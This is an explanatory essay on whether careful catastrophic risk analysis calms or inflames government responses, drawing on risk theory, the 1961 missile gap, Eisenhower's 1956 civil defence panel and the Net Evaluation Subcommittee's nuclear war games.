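# Does rigorous analysis of catastrophic risks calm or inflame policy responses?

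## What counts as calming or inflaming a policy response?

A catastrophic risk analysis is a structured study of how a very large disaster could happen, how likely it is, how bad it would be, or what could reduce the harm. Governments have commissioned and received such studies on nuclear war, reactor accidents and epidemics, and more recently on catastrophes caused by artificial intelligence. The worst of these disasters have never happened, so the studies are often the best information officials have.

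Opinions differ on how rigorous analyses of catastrophic risks affect the people who read them. Careful work might counter exaggerated talk of doom and keep governments from panicking. Or an authoritative account of millions of deaths might frighten people whatever probabilities it gives, and frightened governments do expensive and sometimes dangerous things. A study might also change which measures a government takes without much changing its level of fear.

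In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required the Department of Homeland Security and the federal emergency agency to coordinate a risk assessment covering the next 30 years. *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024) reports that the Act defines an existential risk as the potential for human extinction, and a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide. Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues (2024) wrote the assessment at RAND. Its abstract, as reproduced by the bookseller Menrva Books (2024), lists what it covers for each of six threats, including likelihood and consequences "where feasible", causes, uncertainties, the likely trend over a decade, and ways to reduce the risk.

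### What a risk analysis contains

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave the standard account. A risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario $s_i$, its probability $p_i$ and its damage $x_i$, and the risk is the whole set:

$$R = \{\langle s_i, p_i, x_i \rangle\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \dots, N$$

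Ranking the scenarios by damage and adding up their probabilities, starting from the worst, gives a curve that shows the chance of damage at least as bad as any chosen level. Kaplan and Garrick insisted that this curve is the risk, and that the popular formula "probability times consequence" is misleading. A one-in-ten chance of ten deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths both come to one expected death, but they call for different plans. It therefore helps to separate severity (how bad the outcome would be if the event happened) from probability (how likely the event is over a stated period). Many official documents quantify neither. The engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, writing for the Hoover Institution in 2025, contrasts quantitative analysis with assessments that describe a risk only with adjectives such as "small", which leave readers to supply their own figure.

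Critics of risk analysis have long objected that the list of scenarios is always incomplete, and that the dangerous one may be one nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed, and proposed adding a category for everything not on the list, with its own probability. They also noted that the alternatives to building a reactor need a risk analysis too, which would have the same gap. These replies are reasonable, but a low number will not reassure a reader who distrusts the list, however well the analysts have done the rest.

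Three types of study come up repeatedly, and they fill in different parts of the triplet.

A survivability study assumes that a nuclear war happens and estimates how many people and how much of a society would survive, and how preparation would change that. It need not estimate how likely war is. It usually deals with civil defence, such as shelters, evacuation and supplies. Even here, severity and probability are hard to separate, because civil defence meant to reduce the harm from a war may also change how likely war is. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reproduced by Atomic Archive, describes a dispute over whether civil defence strengthens deterrence, by making American retaliation more credible, or makes war more likely, by persuading people that they could survive one.

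An accident probability study starts instead from the machine. Engineers trace each path to disaster and multiply the chances of failure along it, a method called probabilistic risk assessment. For example, if a cooling pipe broke once in 1,000 years of operation and the backup then failed one time in 100, that path would have a chance of 1 in 100,000 a year. The calculation is wrong if one flood can knock out both. The best-known study of this kind, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, plotted reactor accidents on the same chart as air crashes and dam failures.

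When a danger involves no engineered system to analyze and has no record of past failures, analysts turn to expert elicitation, which collects probability estimates from specialists by a set procedure. Kaplan and Garrick justify this by treating a probability as a degree of belief that can be calibrated against a lottery. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.632 is as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a basket of 1,000. Readers can tell from this comparison exactly what the expert means, but not whether the expert's estimates are any good.

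### Alarm and action

Alarm is what officials believe and fear. Action is what they then do, and the options differ in kind as well as in size:

- **Nothing.** Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a review for the European Environment Agency, include several scares that never led to regulation, among them a claimed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer.
- **Further study.** When critics warned of damage from acid rain, Congress authorised a ten-year research programme.
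- **Protection of the population**, such as shelters, evacuation plans and vaccines.
- **Restrictions on the dangerous activity.** After an Icelandic volcano erupted in April 2010, aviation authorities closed the airspace of northern Europe, and average daily flights fell by more than 80 per cent in three days, according to Meyer (2016), in *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats*.
- **A build-up or race**, in which a government adds to its own dangerous capabilities in order to deter or outpace a rival.

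A build-up can increase the danger that prompted it, and further study can be prudent or a way to put off a decision, so policy responses don't fall on a single scale from mild to severe.

Alarm and action can also move in opposite directions, as they did in American missile policy in 1961. In the late 1950s, US officials expected a "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union would field large numbers of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) before the United States could. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) records that a year earlier the CIA had forecast 150 Soviet missiles on launchers for mid-1961, the Air Force 200, and the Army and Navy 50. After better evidence came in, the *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961) of that September made a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented, but even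 his estimate was only about 50.

The American programme grew anyway. In February 1961, the same month a newspaper reported that the gap was unlikely to materialise, the new Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, proposed doubling the capacity to produce Minuteman, the main American ICBM. By the autumn he was recommending 1,000 Minuteman missiles by the end of fiscal year 1967. The outgoing Eisenhower administration had set a goal of 540 by mid-1964. The different target dates make the comparison rough, but the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VIII* calls the increase substantial. McNamara defended the increase with a doctrine called counterforce, which required enough missiles to strike Soviet forces and still hold some in reserve. The White House aide Carl Kaysen and the Bureau of the Budget pressed unsuccessfully for cuts.

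So alarm about this danger fell while action increased. Officials were still worried more generally. A crisis over Berlin was under way, and the same September estimate projected 75 to 125 Soviet launchers by mid-1963.

Calming a policy response means lowering alarm or keeping action within what the analysis supports. Inflaming it means raising alarm or pushing action beyond that. One study can do both at once if it frightens its readers but also talks them out of a useless measure.

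Restraint can also mean two things. Policy restraint means that a government holds back from measures the evidence does not support. Arms restraint means that it refrains from using, adding to or modernising weapons. A government can show one without the other, though people who dislike nuclear weapons tend to treat them as the same thing. It could cut its arsenal because of a claim that the evidence does not support, which would be arms restraint without policy restraint. It could also add weapons and still show policy restraint, if it had good evidence that a rival was about to attack.

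### Overreaction, underreaction and hindsight

Overreaction means taking measures more burdensome than the evidence available at the time could justify, and underreaction means failing to take measures that this evidence justified. Both definitions apply whether or not the disaster happened.

Meyer defines the terms similarly. He treats underreaction as failing to act early or decisively enough given the knowledge and means available at the time, which excludes unavoidable mistakes. He also sorts errors into misjudgments of probability, misjudgments of severity, and responses of the wrong scale, scope or timing. Calling the 2009 swine flu outbreak simply "a false alarm" would blur these categories because, on his account, the World Health Organization judged the spread of the virus correctly but was slow to recognise and communicate that it was no deadlier than ordinary flu.

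Other scholars define overreaction differently. In *Incomplete assessments*, Bavli, Sutton and colleagues (2026) call a policy an overreaction when its net cost exceeds its benefit, regardless of what officials could have known. In *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment*, Moshe Maor counts costs and benefits that are "objective and/or perceived", so a policy can be an overreaction partly because people think it is. Maor's definition is useful for studying blame, but much less useful for finding out whether a study misled a government.

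Hansen and Tickner counted a regulatory false positive only where authorities had acted against a suspected risk and science later gave high confidence that the risk did not exist. Of 88 alleged cases they accepted four: the American swine flu campaign of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a corn blight. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, including acid rain, and in another third the science remained unsettled. Replying to an earlier publication of the same count, Cox (2007) argued in *Regulatory False Positives* that its criteria label highly uncertain risks "real" where nobody has shown harm. The count also establishes whether a danger existed, not whether the response was proportionate. Because a government can overreact to a real danger or respond sensibly to one that later proves imaginary, four out of 88 is not an estimate of how often governments overreact. Meyer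 thinks nobody knows which error is more common.

Judging by outcomes has a built-in bias against prevention. Take a measure that costs 1 million dollars and would avert a loss of 100 million, where the chance of the disaster is 5 per cent. The preventable loss, meaning the part of the expected harm that the measure would avert, is 5 million dollars, so the measure is a bargain. Yet in 19 cases out of 20 the disaster would not have come anyway, and the money will look wasted. In the twentieth case, if the measure works, the disaster also fails to come, and the money looks wasted again. (Real cases are less tidy. If risk is a curve and not an average, a government may reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid ruin, so the border of overreaction is a broad one.)

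The millennium bug is the familiar example. Before 1 January 2000, many organisations paid to repair computers that stored years as two digits and might have failed at the date change. Australia and New Zealand then reported nothing worse than bus ticket machines printing the wrong date. The agencies in charge credited the repairs. Sceptics had already argued that most of the money was wasted, and eWeek's *Some Perspective 5 Years After Y2K* dismissed the benefits claimed afterwards as rationalisation. Both explanations are consistent with how little went wrong. Choosing between them would require evidence from similar organisations that did little, or from the faults the engineers actually found.

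Hindsight also distorts judgments after real disasters. Meyer cites the early warnings of genocide in Rwanda, which writers have described as plentiful but which, on closer examination, often lacked specificity or credibility. Inquiries also tend to look for underreaction. Bavli and colleagues examined 25 articles in which the medical journal *The BMJ* reviewed the Covid-19 response of three countries, and found that less than 1 per cent of the text discussed harm from the countermeasures. Word counts are a crude measure, but none of the articles weighed costs against benefits, so they could hardly have detected an overreaction.

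### Did the study cause the response?

Governments commission studies when they are already worried, so when heavy spending follows a frightening report, the report is often not the cause. The missile gap controversy began this way. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test, and within weeks it launched the first artificial satellites. Those events prompted the estimate that the CIA (1975), in an internal history, treats as the start of the controversy. Anyone who compared only the dates of the estimate and the later outcry would think the estimate had caused alarm that came from the Soviet launches.

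Crises can also coincide with reports, as the Berlin crisis did in 1961. Officials may cite a study to support something they had already decided to do. Restraint leaves fewer traces than action, since a programme that an official quietly drops after reading a reassuring analysis may never appear in a budget, so the historical record over-represents cases of inflaming.

Four kinds of evidence bear on the question. From most to least persuasive about what governments do, they are:

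1. **A decision traced in the documents.** Memoranda can reveal who read the study, what they wanted beforehand and which reasons they gave afterwards. The papers of 1961 preserve both McNamara's argument and the losing case for cuts. Secrecy is the main obstacle (the published September estimate still has lines missing), and Meyer points out that some cases need a degree of access to papers and witnesses that only public inquiries enjoy.
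2. **A randomised experiment.** Researchers decide by chance who reads a risk estimate, so a difference between the groups larger than chance would produce comes from the reading. On alarm alone this is the best evidence there is. But participants in an experiment are not running a country, and what they say they would support is a weak guide to what a cabinet would do.
3. **A before-and-after comparison.** This is better at ruling causes out than at establishing them. If a build-up was already in the budget when the report arrived, the report did not start it. If the build-up came later, a dozen other things may have started it.
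4. **A participant's memoir.** Memoirs suggest where to look in the archive and sometimes describe conversations that nobody wrote down. They also come from people who know how the story ended and have reputations to protect.

McNamara's recollections show the problem with relying on memoirs. In WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, an interview he gave long afterwards, he said that the Air Force had misread the data, that his view had coincided with the CIA's, and that "with hindsight" American superiority was very clear. That may well describe his position once in office. But the CIA's 1960 forecast of 150 missiles was three times the Army and Navy's and much closer to the Air Force's. The interview omits this, and it emerges only from the briefing notes of May 1961.

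## Why might a sober analysis calm officials, and why might it alarm them?

The reassuring missile estimate of September 1961 did not stop the American build-up, but one case can't show whether careful analysis generally calms officials. Writers on risk have described several ways it could calm or alarm them, and most of these explanations can be tested against archives or in experiments.

### Reasons to expect calm

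The simplest way a study can calm people is by correcting their beliefs, but this works only if those beliefs were too gloomy. The Panel on the Human Effects of Nuclear Weapons Development (1956), eleven academics, administrators and others who advised President Eisenhower in secret, thought the American public was wrong in both directions. Many people believed that air defences would let through no more than a few bombs. Many others accepted that an attack could succeed but were sure that nobody could do anything useful about it. An accurate report would alarm the people who trusted the air defences and might hearten the fatalists.

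If a study affects readers by correcting their beliefs, their estimates of the risk should move toward its figures, whether they started too high or too low. If the study frightened even readers who had expected worse, correction would not explain their fear.

A sober analysis might also calm officials by giving them numbers to act on instead of dread. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2001), in *The Laws of Fear*, concluded that people make many mistakes about risk, and that sensible policies will follow the statistical evidence instead. An official who has a probability for each danger can rank them and spend accordingly. But a small probability means little by itself. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, describes a study in which people offered about the same insurance premium against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. Researchers have tried to fix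 this by placing a risk on a scale beside other scenarios, roughly as the chart in the Reactor Safety Study did.

Numbers should calm readers mainly when a report includes comparisons. Officials who have absorbed the numbers should ask for less money when the probability is lower. If they want the same budget whatever the probability, they still feel the dread.

Analysts can also calm readers by showing where the damage stops. *The Cold War Conception of Nuclear Reality* (Oakes, 1993) examines Project East River, a civil defence study that US government agencies commissioned from a consortium of universities in 1951. The study's report was meant to reassure people who felt hopeless as well as alarm those who were complacent. The researchers conceded that the problem could overwhelm anyone who looked at it whole, so they divided civil defence into smaller and smaller parts until they reached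 tasks that somebody could carry out. They also warned that an attack would do much more damage than the public, or even many responsible officials, realised.

Oakes thinks this picture of a manageable war had a political use. The United States was relying on the threat of nuclear retaliation, and he argues that Americans would accept that policy only if they believed its failure would be tolerable. His evidence is about what the planners intended. A travelling exhibition with a similar message drew 1.1 million visitors in 1952, but we can't tell from attendance whether anyone left less afraid.

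If visible limits do calm people, they should become less fatalistic and more willing to prepare. They might also become more willing to risk a war, which supporters of arms restraint would hardly welcome, even though it would reflect lower alarm.

### Reasons to expect alarm

The best-known argument for alarm is probability neglect, in which people react to how bad an outcome is and give little weight to how likely it is. Sunstein traces it to strong emotion, and his clearest evidence is an experiment on electric shocks. Participants imagined facing either a 20-dollar penalty or a painful but harmless shock, and said what they would pay to avoid it. The median offer to avoid the penalty rose from 1 dollar at a 1 per cent chance to 18 dollars at a 99 per cent chance, while offers to avoid the shock varied far less with the probability.

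Analysing catastrophes requires describing horrible outcomes in detail, and readers may remember the scenario but forget the probability printed beside it. Sunstein cites research from 1994 in which people became more worried after discussing a low-probability risk, even though the discussion consisted mostly of credible assurances that harm was extremely unlikely. He also notes that President George W. Bush, when urging Americans to fly again after the attacks of September 2001, called flying patriotic and did not dwell on the odds.

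In Sunstein's account, people still respond to large differences in probability, though less than they should, and they pay more attention to the odds when they can see what a precaution costs. Neglecting probability can also produce complacency, because people tend to sort situations into "safe" and "unsafe" and treat a small risk as zero. In one study he cites, 90 per cent of people said they would not wear a seat belt after learning that the chance of dying on a single trip was 0.00000025. A government has less freedom to treat small risks as zero, because a risk of 1 in 500,000 across 200 million people means 400 expected victims. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein therefore recommends vivid reminders of disaster to counter neglect of such dangers, using the same emotional response that he blames for overreaction.

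He also concedes that people may do well to concentrate on the worst case when nobody can assign a probability, a point that matters more for nuclear war than for seat belts. An official who seems to be neglecting a probability may simply not believe it, and that doubt may be reasonable when the disaster has never happened.

The prediction is still fairly specific. Support for action should rise with the death toll but hardly change when the stated probability changes tenfold. Experimenters can test this by keeping the scenario the same and varying only the probability.

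In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) argue that disputes over risk are partly disputes between cultural worldviews, and that expert cost-benefit analysis hides this. They reject the view that the public is simply confused and needs experts to do the calculations. If they are right, a low accident probability won't calm somebody who dislikes nuclear power because of the kind of society it seems to require. Two readers with different worldviews could disagree more after reading the same report, which neither correction nor probability neglect would predict.

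An availability cascade, unlike probability neglect, requires a group of people. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) starts from the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people judge an event to be likely when examples come easily to mind. When someone voices a fear, others who know little about the subject take it as information and repeat it. The more they talk, the more easily examples come to mind, and the more plausible the fear seems. People with private doubts then go along to protect their reputations, so listeners hear fewer objections than exist.

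It is reasonable for people who know little to borrow beliefs from others. The process can also do good by forcing a sluggish public to face a long-neglected problem. But "availability entrepreneurs" can exploit it by trying to start cascades that suit their agendas. Kuran and Sunstein's examples include companies that publicise huge punitive damages awards to win support for changes in the law, and environmental groups that point to the Chernobyl reactor accident or the toxic waste site at Love Canal in New York.

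A frightening study could give such people material to use. Yet the remedies that Kuran and Sunstein propose rely heavily on analysis: peer review, cost-benefit tests, an accessible database of scientific information, and better insulation of civil servants from mass demands. They evidently expect rigorous work to calm people who read it in the right setting. If they are right, publicity should matter more than content. A leaked study should cause more trouble than a secret one with the same findings, and officials caught in a cascade should sound more alarmed in public than in their private papers. Secrecy offers only partial protection, however, because a cascade can also run inside a small group such as a classified committee.

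Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, asked why dangers that experts rate as minor often cause strong public concern and large economic effects. They describe information about a risk as a signal that passes through "amplification stations", including news media, cultural groups and networks of acquaintances. People react to the amplified signal, and their reactions have further effects. The scientist who communicates the assessment is also a station, so on this account analysts' choice of words and comparisons shapes the signal before it reaches the newspapers.

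In June 1956, for example, a committee of doctors and other scientists reported that the radiation dose from weapons-test fallout was small compared with background radiation. The day the report came out, the Atomic Energy Commission (1956) wrote to Eisenhower to reassure him about what it called "misleading headlines" in the Washington press. The commission ran the tests, so it was not a neutral judge of the headlines. Still, it was worried about the coverage rather than the report, which was itself reassuring.

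If amplification is at work, alarm should increase with distance from the original document. Officials who read the study should be calmer than colleagues who read about it in a newspaper. Jagiello and Hills (2018) cite an experiment in which people amplified the risk in a message as they passed it along a chain. But research published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE, 2001) concluded that the amplification framework was better at raising questions than at explaining the effects of the media. It portrayed the public as sophisticated users of the media who also draw on their own experience. The theory also allows each station that relays a message to strengthen or weaken it, so it can fit any result unless somebody says beforehand which stations will do what.

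Nothing described so far requires anyone to mislead. Threat inflation is the presentation of a danger as greater than a disinterested reading of the evidence would show, and the people usually suspected of it are those who gain from the fear. The political scientists Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer, who edited a 2009 book on American policy after the attacks of 2001, use the term in much this sense. The standard case study is Chaim Kaufmann's 2004 article on the selling of the Iraq war. Kaufmann argued that the Bush administration exaggerated the danger from Iraq and that open debate failed to expose the exaggeration, as it should have. He attributed this failure partly to the government's control over intelligence and to presidents' authority in foreign affairs.

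This predicts that estimates will line up with budgets, and that public claims will go further than the classified analysis behind them. The missile forecasts of 1960 fit this only partly. The Air Force, which would operate the American ICBMs, gave the highest numbers, but the CIA, which had no missiles to buy, came close behind. Interests can also pull estimates down. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted to keep testing, and Oakes's civil defence planners wanted the public to tolerate deterrence, so both had reasons to make radiation or war look bearable.

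John Mueller, another political scientist, holds that Americans habitually overrate threats to their security. He made this case about terrorism in *Overblown* (2006) and about nuclear weapons in *Atomic Obsession* (2010), where he argued that alarm had led to wasteful and harmful policies. If he is right, a sober analysis of a security threat should nearly always calm the officials who take it seriously and lead them to do less.

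The natural reply is that governments may have prevented the feared attacks, just as computer repairs may explain why so little went wrong on 1 January 2000. For the Cold War, Mueller answers that Soviet leaders did not want another world war, with or without American nuclear weapons. Soviet documents are far more direct evidence of what those leaders wanted than the absence of a war is. To show that exaggerating threats is a habit, Mueller would also need to count the threats that governments wrongly dismissed, not only the famous scares.

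### A worked example

Even with all the figures available, it is easy to misjudge how a study has affected its readers. In an invented example, officials believe that a nuclear attack has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, that it would kill the whole population, and that no precaution would help. A study then finds that the yearly chance is 3 per cent, that an attack would kill 30 per cent of the population, and that shelters would save a third of those who would otherwise die.

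| | What officials believed | What the study finds |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths if an attack happens (share of population) | 100% | 30% |
| Chance of an attack in a year | 1% | 3% |
| Expected loss per year (share of population) | 1% | 0.9% |
| Preventable loss per year (share of population) | 0% | 0.3% |

Severity falls by more than two thirds but probability triples, so the expected loss in a country of 100 million people falls only slightly, from 1 million deaths a year to 900,000. The preventable loss, which seemed to be zero, is now 300,000 deaths a year.

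Whether this study calms its readers depends on which row they look at. Someone who neglects probability would see the lower death toll and feel relieved, even though an attack is three times as likely as they had thought. Someone who cares mostly about the chance of war would be more frightened, especially if the author states it over a decade, since 3 per cent a year becomes about 26 per cent over ten years. An official who asks only what money can buy would look into the cost of shelters.

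The study could have made officials less afraid even as it led them to spend more. They had previously spent nothing because they thought nothing would work, and the study corrected them. A large shelter budget would then be reasonable if the shelters cost less than the value of the lives they were expected to save. A historian who later found that budget might wrongly conclude that the study had inflamed the government.

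The arithmetic leaves out two things. First, shelters could lose their benefit if they made leaders bolder and an attack more likely. With shelters an attack would kill 20 per cent, so a rise in its yearly chance from 3 to 4.5 per cent would bring the expected loss back to 0.9 per cent. Second, when harm is measured by expected loss, the death of everyone is just over three times as bad as the death of 30 per cent. Many people would say that it is far worse, because nobody is left to rebuild, and for them the study is better news than the third row of the table suggests.

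### The secret panel of 1956

Eisenhower's panel faced a version of this problem. According to minutes of the National Security Council, the President's senior forum for defence and foreign policy, Eisenhower wanted to know how much of a nuclear war people would be able or willing to take. He feared that weapons development might pass the limits of human endurance without anybody noticing. He also wanted the study kept fairly confidential and preferred "down-to-earth" people to professors. The panel he got included a psychiatrist, an anthropologist, a sociologist, a retired Air Force general and a newspaper editor.

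The panel assumed an attack that destroyed about 90 metropolitan centres and caused 50 million casualties, of whom at least 30 million would die within a few months. It judged that such an attack on an unprepared public might well lead to "national disintegration". The panel then considered the same attack, with the same physical damage, on Americans who had spent several years discussing the danger in small groups and learning what to do about it. It expected these people to support both the government and the war effort. The panel attributed most of the difference to knowledge alone, reasoning that people who suffer far more than they expected tend to turn on those in authority.

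The Panel on the Human Effects of Nuclear Weapons Development judged that greater awareness of what nuclear weapons do would create public attitudes that "tend to restrain" leaders from starting a general war. The members were less sure of this judgement than of their others because they lacked specialists on foreign countries. They noted that people might support a war if they expected a first strike to spare them from retaliation. Some members thought that religious fervour or extreme nationalism could produce support for war in a few nations even where retaliation was almost certain, but others disagreed. The panel did not estimate how leaders would react to secret studies, such as the briefings that Eisenhower and Kennedy received.

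The panel warned that if people learned only about the damage, fear would lead most of them to want to avoid nuclear war at any cost. Public support would then weaken for any policy that carried a substantial risk of nuclear war, including policies designed to defend freedom. The panel therefore wanted people to learn about national goals and about countermeasures that could reduce the harm, as well as about weapons effects. It expected that a public taught this way would value leaders who settled disputes without war, and would also accept more spending on military and civil defence. The panel, which took deterrence for granted, saw the loss of support caused by fear alone as a failure of public education, though a supporter of disarmament might call it restraint.

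The panel's members called their conclusions "only a judgment", based on wartime bombing surveys, disaster studies and opinion polls. They knew that British planners before the Second World War had overestimated how badly people would behave under bombing, and they asked the government to test their conclusions systematically. They should have worried more about their finding that about 62 per cent of Americans knew what civil defence was for, but probably no more than 3 per cent had become significantly involved in it. The panel blamed the mass media campaigns that had produced the awareness, and expected group discussion to work better. As an illustration, it described how its own members had been briefed, had argued and had come away feeling changed. But they were only eleven people who had agreed to spend months on the subject, so their experience was weak evidence of how the public would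 respond.

The officials who received the report worried mainly about its effect on everyone else. The planning staff's National Security Council memorandum, *The Human Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1957), listed good reasons for the discussion programme, including the hope that it would weaken the popular notion that war was inevitable. But the staff also feared that the programme would cause apathy or hysteria, that it would increase "preventive-war or peace-at-any-price sentiment", and that the Soviet Union might see it as preparation for an American attack. The Federal Civil Defense Administration's *Report to the National Security Council by the Federal Civil Defense Administrator* records that Eisenhower approved an order for further study in February 1957. When the National Security Council returned to the matter, he said that dramatic efforts to inform the public would create hysteria,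 and he favoured a gradual approach through private discussion groups.

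## How did presidents respond to secret studies of nuclear war, and what happened when one leaked?

Eisenhower feared that dramatic information would make the public hysterical, but he asked for plenty of it himself. In the late 1950s the Net Evaluation Subcommittee told him every year how a nuclear war might go and how many people it would kill. It calculated casualties weapon by weapon, whereas the secret panel of 1956 had assumed a figure and asked how the survivors would behave. The subcommittee went on reporting to Kennedy, and enough minutes and memoranda have since come out of the archives to show what the two presidents heard and asked and, in some cases, what they did about it.

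### The yearly war game

In *A Net Evaluation Subcommittee* (1958), James Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, circulated Eisenhower's directive for the subcommittee, which was to estimate how much direct injury the Soviet Union could inflict on the continental United States in a general war, taking American defence programmes into account. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officer, presided. The other members headed the CIA, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civil defence agency and two committees on internal security. A staff drawn largely from the armed services and the CIA wrote the reports, each about a war roughly three years in the future. The President approved the assumptions and decided who could read each report.

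The National Security Council's *1958 Report of the Net Evaluation Subcommittee* (1958) describes how the staff estimated the damage from a nuclear war. They wrote one war plan for each side and played the two against each other once. The imagined war began at midnight on the night of 14 May 1961 with two hidden bombs, one in Soviet diplomatic premises in Washington and the other in the Soviet UN delegation's offices in New York. Missiles, bombers and submarines then attacked cities, air defences and the bases of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which flew the American nuclear bombers. SAC's first planes took off six minutes into the war. After 30 hours the staff declared the exchange over, listed every point where a weapon had gone off, and used the list to calculate deaths, burnt area, fallout and lost industry.

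In this game, 553 weapons exploded in or near the United States. Of the country's 179 million people, 12 million died at once and 50 million within a year. Radiation caused most of the later casualties. In the Soviet Union, 114 million of 206 million people were dead after six months. The staff still thought it "highly probable" that the United States would survive as a nation.

The table gives the results of four reports. Its other figures come from the National Security Archive's summary of the declassified documents, *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014), and from the National Security Council's *Oral Report* (1963).

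| Report | War imagined | American deaths | Staff's judgment of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Soviet attack in 1960 | 46 or 85 million, depending on alert | Both countries devastated |
| 1958 | Soviet surprise attack in 1961 | 50 million | Balance of strength with the United States |
| 1961 | Soviet surprise attack in 1963 | 48 to 71 million | Destruction almost too vast to assess |
| 1963 | First strike by either side, 1964 to 1968 | 93 to 134 million if the Soviet Union struck first; 63 million in 1964 if the United States did | No advantage to either side |

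The lower figure for 1957 is for an attack made when American air defences were at high readiness. The totals had risen very fast. According to the National Security Archive, a forerunner of the subcommittee estimated in 1954 that the worst attack it considered would kill fewer than 10 million people in industrial areas.

In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, a report like the one from 1958 gave one scenario and one damage figure, with no probability. Because the staff played the game only once, they could not show how much the result might have varied with luck. They admitted to guessing at the Soviet stockpile, Soviet tactics and even the strength of American forces in 1961. But they argued that their conclusions were probably valid because the same ones recurred from year to year. This argument is weak because a staff that uses similar methods and intelligence every year will also repeat its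 mistakes.

One of those mistakes was large. The 1958 game had 234 warheads from Soviet intercontinental missiles exploding on American targets in 1961, and the Center for Public Integrity reports that experts now put the Soviet force that year at only 10 such missiles. The error did less to the death toll than one might expect, since those warheads carried under a tenth of the explosive power that hit the country. Bombers delivered most of the rest, and the staff were probably generous with those too. In the game 750 bombers crossed American radar, whereas a later count quoted by The American Prospect gives the Soviet Union 135 long-range bombers in October 1962. (The staff included medium bombers, so the two numbers don't match exactly.)

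Other errors made the figures too low. The National Security Archive's *Long-Classified U.S. Estimates of Nuclear War Casualties During the Cold War* (2022) holds that official studies regularly underestimated deaths and destruction. The subcommittee's summaries hardly mention mass fires, which can do more damage than blast. The reports therefore probably understated the effects of nuclear weapons, even though they overstated the Soviet arsenal.

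### Eisenhower and the human limit

The National Security Council (1957) minutes for 12 November 1957 show little alarm. General Gerald Thomas, the staff director, told the council that a Soviet attack in 1960 could kill between a quarter and a half of all Americans and virtually wipe out the leadership in Washington. Eisenhower wondered whether the Soviet Union would dare to mobilise openly beforehand, since the Americans might see it and strike first. He also noticed that the country seemed to lose more people when its forces were on full alert than when an attack surprised them, and Thomas explained that each side could hit harder under full alert. Eisenhower afterwards changed the assumptions for later games so that each would examine one type of attack.

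Eisenhower may have been more shaken than the official minutes suggest, since minutes seldom record a president's mood. But his questions were those of a retired general checking a staff exercise.

Eisenhower reacted more strongly a year later. In the 1957 game SAC had aimed at military targets. For 1958 he had asked the staff to work out how to paralyse the Soviet Union immediately, so they attacked every Soviet city with more than 25,000 people. According to the National Security Council (1958) minutes for 20 November, he told the Joint Chiefs that he could remember when the military had no more than 70 targets in the Soviet Union and believed that destroying them would be enough. In the 1958 game the SAC alert force alone struck 341 target areas. Eisenhower said that the devastation described that morning would already have destroyed the Soviet will to fight, and that one could not go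 on to demand "100 per cent pulverization" because there was a limit to what people could endure.

This is one of the clearest cases in the archives of a study leading a president to want less. The excess that bothered him followed partly from his own instructions, but he saw it only after the staff had worked out what those instructions entailed.

At the same meeting, Eisenhower's national security adviser, Gordon Gray, proposed a further study of which targets would best deter a Soviet attack. The options were a mainly military list and an "optimum mix" of military, urban and industrial targets. Eisenhower agreed to the study and wanted a list of targets whose destruction would paralyse the Soviet Union "most economically".

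General Thomas Hickey, who had taken over from Thomas, finished the study in October 1959. The National Security Archive describes it as so secret that even the regular members of the subcommittee didn't know about it. Only Hickey and his staff produced it, although Gray had told Eisenhower that the State Department's knowledge and views would matter. Gerard Smith, the department's head of policy planning, had raised questions about morality and over-destruction after the 1958 briefing.

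They recommended the mix. They predicted that such an attack, if it succeeded, would cause casualties of more than 35 per cent in the Soviet Union and 15 per cent in China, and would leave the United States able to prevail ultimately. They added that this would become "questionable" once the Soviet Union had a long-range missile force. The prediction that the United States could prevail, without that caveat, became the premise of the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP, the first unified American plan for nuclear war, which Eisenhower approved in late 1960.

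The study also set a technical standard that pushed numbers up. Hickey's staff wanted a 90 per cent probability of achieving the intended damage to each target. They put the chance of delivering a weapon at between 75 and 90 per cent. If each weapon has a 75 per cent chance of arriving, and always destroys its target when it does, one weapon falls short of the standard. Two independent weapons exceed it, since

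$$1 - 0.25^2 \approx 0.94$$

The SIOP's planners routinely required a 90 per cent or higher chance of destroying each target. Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, and some Army and Navy leaders objected that this produced overkill. The rule sounds quite reasonable for any single target, but it increased the number of weapons required without anyone having to be frightened.

In June 1961 the Joint Chiefs estimated that the finished plan would kill 108 million of the Soviet Union's 217 million people if the full force were used, according to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011). The smaller force on alert would cause about 80 million casualties. In the 1958 game, which had struck Eisenhower as more than sufficient, 114 million died. The two calculations rest on different assumptions, most obviously that the 1958 game began with a surprise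 attack on SAC. Even so, the request prompted by Eisenhower's sense of excess had produced a plan that was about as destructive.

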